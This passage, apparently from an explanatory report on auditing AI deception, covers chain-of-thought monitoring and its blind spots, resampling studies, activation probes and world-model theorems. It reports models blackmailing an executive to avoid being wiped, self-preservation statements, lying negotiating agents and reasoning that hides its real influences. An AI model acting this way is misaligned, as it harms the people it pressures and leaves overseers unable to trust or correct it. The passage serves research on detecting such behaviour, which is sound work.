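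Even a complete log doesn't show why the language model wrote the candidates it did. A model that has learned which lies work may draft a good one immediately, so the simulation may add little. The log then shows only why the program selected that lie over the other candidates.

### Can a monitor rely on written reasoning?

For the single-response version of their simulation, Liu and colleagues told a language model to write an imaginary conversation for each candidate message, with specific lines for both sides, and to end with a list of rewards. The result resembles a program's log, but the model writes the rewards itself instead of code calculating them. An auditor can check some of this. For example, if the seller's cost is 43 and an imagined negotiation ends at 55, the reward should be 12, so a listed reward of 18 doesn't come from that negotiation. Even a correct list may not explain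 the choice, because the model could have been inclined towards one message before it wrote any of the conversations.

Reasoning models usually write without a template like this. The text they write before answering is called a chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads this text and flags signs of bad intentions, as the monitor did for buyers in Coffey and colleagues' car negotiations. Monitoring can only find what the model writes down. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing chains of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring is less informative for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

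A model may also write down a motive that had little effect on its decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a scenario from earlier research. An AI assistant at a consulting firm reads in the company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him.

The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that had led to blackmail from each of four open models. They cut each text just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They then compared the outcomes when the model wrote something with a different meaning at that point with the outcomes when the sentence was there:

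importance = D(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if they are identical.

This measure is flawed because a model that leaves an idea out of one sentence often writes it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it reappeared, and counted how many attempts it took before the idea stopped reappearing. They call this number the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance again, using only the continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

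Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In a choice between two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were more like rationalisations than causes, but they don't regard this as definitive evidence about whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

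Planning sentences come out as important partly because of how the method works. If a plan to blackmail the executive never appears in a continuation, the model has probably chosen to do something else. The same would be true of agent S in the three-item negotiation if it wrote "I'll say that C is my favourite", because writing that sentence is practically the same as making the decision.

An auditor would learn more from a sentence such as "P will think I'm making a sacrifice, so it should accept". Suppose S lies in 60% of continuations that contain this prediction and in 20% of those that don't contain it in any form. Then the prediction probably contributed to the lie. If S lies in 60% of both, the sentence may have had no effect, or S may have made the prediction without writing it down. Resampling text can't distinguish these two explanations.

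Inserting a handwritten sentence into a model's reasoning can give a misleading result. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Sentences they wrote or took from other chains of thought had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. So if an auditor inserts a handwritten sentence and the decision doesn't change, the reasoning may still have influenced it.

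### Influences that the model never mentions

A model's written reasoning sometimes omits the most important influence on its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model noticeably more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

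Macar and colleagues then pasted the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish it 100 times, and repeated this with longer portions. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had slightly biased many steps. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning with a hint, so the model was probably reconsidering less. They call this "nudged reasoning" and warn that a monitor may not find any single sentence that counts as the lie.

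An auditor can still detect such an influence by comparing many chains of thought. Macar and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in names, which suggested different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention gender or ethnicity in their reasoning, but certain sentences, such as a comment that the applicant was overqualified, affected the decision and appeared more often for some names than for others. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

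A similar comparison might work for S. The auditor could collect S's written reasoning from many negotiations with trusting partners and many with sceptical ones, then look for sentences that are more common when the partner is trusting. If S wrote more about how to describe its values and less about what its partner wanted when dealing with trusting partners, that would suggest that their trust affected its planning, even if S never mentioned that trust.

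Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 50-sentence chain of thought requires 5,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to investigating cases afterwards than to monitoring an agent as it works.

### How can researchers read a network's plans?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate its output. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one piece of information from these activations. For each possible answer k, it calculates

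score(k) = w(k) · g

Here g is a list of activations, and w(k) is a list of weights for answer k, with one weight for each activation. To score an answer, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Its output is the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on examples whose answers they already know, then test the probe on new examples.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to look for plans in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned by trial and error, and its designers hadn't given it a simulator. Bush and colleagues looked for three kinds of evidence that it had learned to plan anyway.

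The researchers first trained probes to predict the agent's future moves. For each square on the board, one probe used only the 32 activations for that square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A probe can sometimes succeed by computing an answer that the network doesn't represent, so they also trained probes on the picture of the board. Those did far worse, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer.

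The probes' predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes seemed to abandon a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely, apparently because it used the extra time to improve the plan.

Finally, they changed the plan to see whether the agent would act differently. They chose puzzles with a short solution, which the agent normally preferred, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights to the activations so that the network would represent the longer route. For comparison, they also tried adding random weights. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed.

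| Layer | Longer walk, probe weights | Longer walk, random weights | Longer push, probe weights | Longer push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' weights did much better on average than random weights in every layer, though the results with random weights varied a lot. Of the three experiments, this one matters most to an auditor, because a network can contain information it never uses.

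Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan. Sokoban has no other players, and a box always moves the same way when pushed. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to plan internally without anyone designing it to, but not that it can plan by predicting what another agent will believe.

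### Could a probe detect deception?

An auditor could train a probe on activations from honest and deceptive messages, such as those in the *Telling FIBS* dataset, then use it to flag new deceptive messages. The main difficulty is making sure that the probe detects deception and not something that happens to accompany it. For example, if the sellers in the training data lie only when an item is defective, a probe that detects defective items would appear to detect lies. The auditor could check for this by testing the probe on messages from sellers who admit the defect.

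The training examples also determine what kind of deception a probe can find. A probe trained on false statements might miss most of the deception in Casey and colleagues' original death-room game, where the informed agent usually misled the others by luring them or staying silent.

A probe's precision would be lower when lies are rare, as it is for detectors that read messages. Activation steering made the informed agent more honest in the death-room game, so a developer could use it to prevent deception, but it doesn't reveal whether a particular message was deceptive.

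A deception probe also wouldn't show why S lied. For that, an auditor would want to know whether S expected P to believe the claim about item C, and could adapt Bush and colleagues' three steps:

1. Train a probe to read from S's activations whether S expects P to accept the one-sided division.
2. Compare it with a predictor that sees only the conversation.
3. Change the activations so that S expects P to refuse, then check whether S stops lying.

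The comparison in the second step is essential because Li and colleagues' experiment showed that an outsider can learn a lot about a negotiator from the conversation alone. A probe that did no better than an outsider wouldn't be evidence of special insight inside S. The third step would be like replacing the opponent model in a search program, but in a trained network. It would be convincing only if the change affected S's expectation about P and little else.

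An auditor could find *EpiAgent*'s guess about the other side's private information without a probe, but would have to change the guess to learn whether it affected the agent's messages.

### Does every capable agent contain an opponent model?

An auditor can recover some of an agent's knowledge from its choices alone, without access to its activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many different goals, each involving up to n steps. The proof covers imperfect agents, as long as their chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

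Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain result. Anyone who can set the agent's goals and observe its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The auditor gets the estimate by having the agent choose between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose the auditor tells the lamp seller to make 50 offers at 60 dollars, and to decide beforehand whether to aim for at most k acceptances or for more than k. If the seller aims for more than k when k is 24 or less, and for at most k when k is 25 or more, it is behaving as if about half of its offers will be accepted.

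For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate can be off by at most 7.5 percentage points. The formula is less useful for rare events. If a partner sees through a lie 1% of the time, the estimate can be off by up to 1.5 points, which is more than the probability being estimated. A capable agent could therefore be unaware of a small risk of getting caught.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

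The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never chooses at random. Neither assumption holds for a typical language-model negotiator. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with limited information and to agents that choose randomly, as long as their failure rate is below 50%. Randomness makes the estimate less precise. With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and goals of 201 steps, the maximum error is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an agent that doesn't choose randomly.

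In principle, the "environment" can include other agents. If a buyer always responds to the same message in the same situation with the same probabilities, the mathematics treats the buyer like any other part of the seller's surroundings. Real negotiations fit the assumptions less well:

- **The probabilities can't change over time.** A buyer that learns from earlier deals will respond differently later.
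- **Every situation must be reachable from every other.** A buyer that discovers a lie may never trust the seller again.
- **The agent must be good at many goals.** A seller trained only to make a profit might do badly if an auditor asked it to aim for a certain number of refusals.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally even though its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. A bidder that lies once to win a contract immediately might be such an agent.

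When the theorem does apply, it recovers predictions about what a partner will do, which may not rest on a model of the partner's beliefs. For example, S's choices might reveal that it expects P to accept the one-sided division 70% of the time after the lie and 40% without it. S could expect this because it represents what P believes, or because it remembers what worked on similar partners.

S's expectations could also be wrong. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same method recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. If the lie works 50% of the time but S expects 70%, the auditor would find 70%, which is the more useful figure for judging why S lied.

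But Richens and colleagues emphasise that the theorem proves only that the agent has a model, not that it uses the model to plan. A seller that knows exactly how much a lie would earn but never lies could make the same choices in the auditor's tests as a seller that lies whenever it is profitable.
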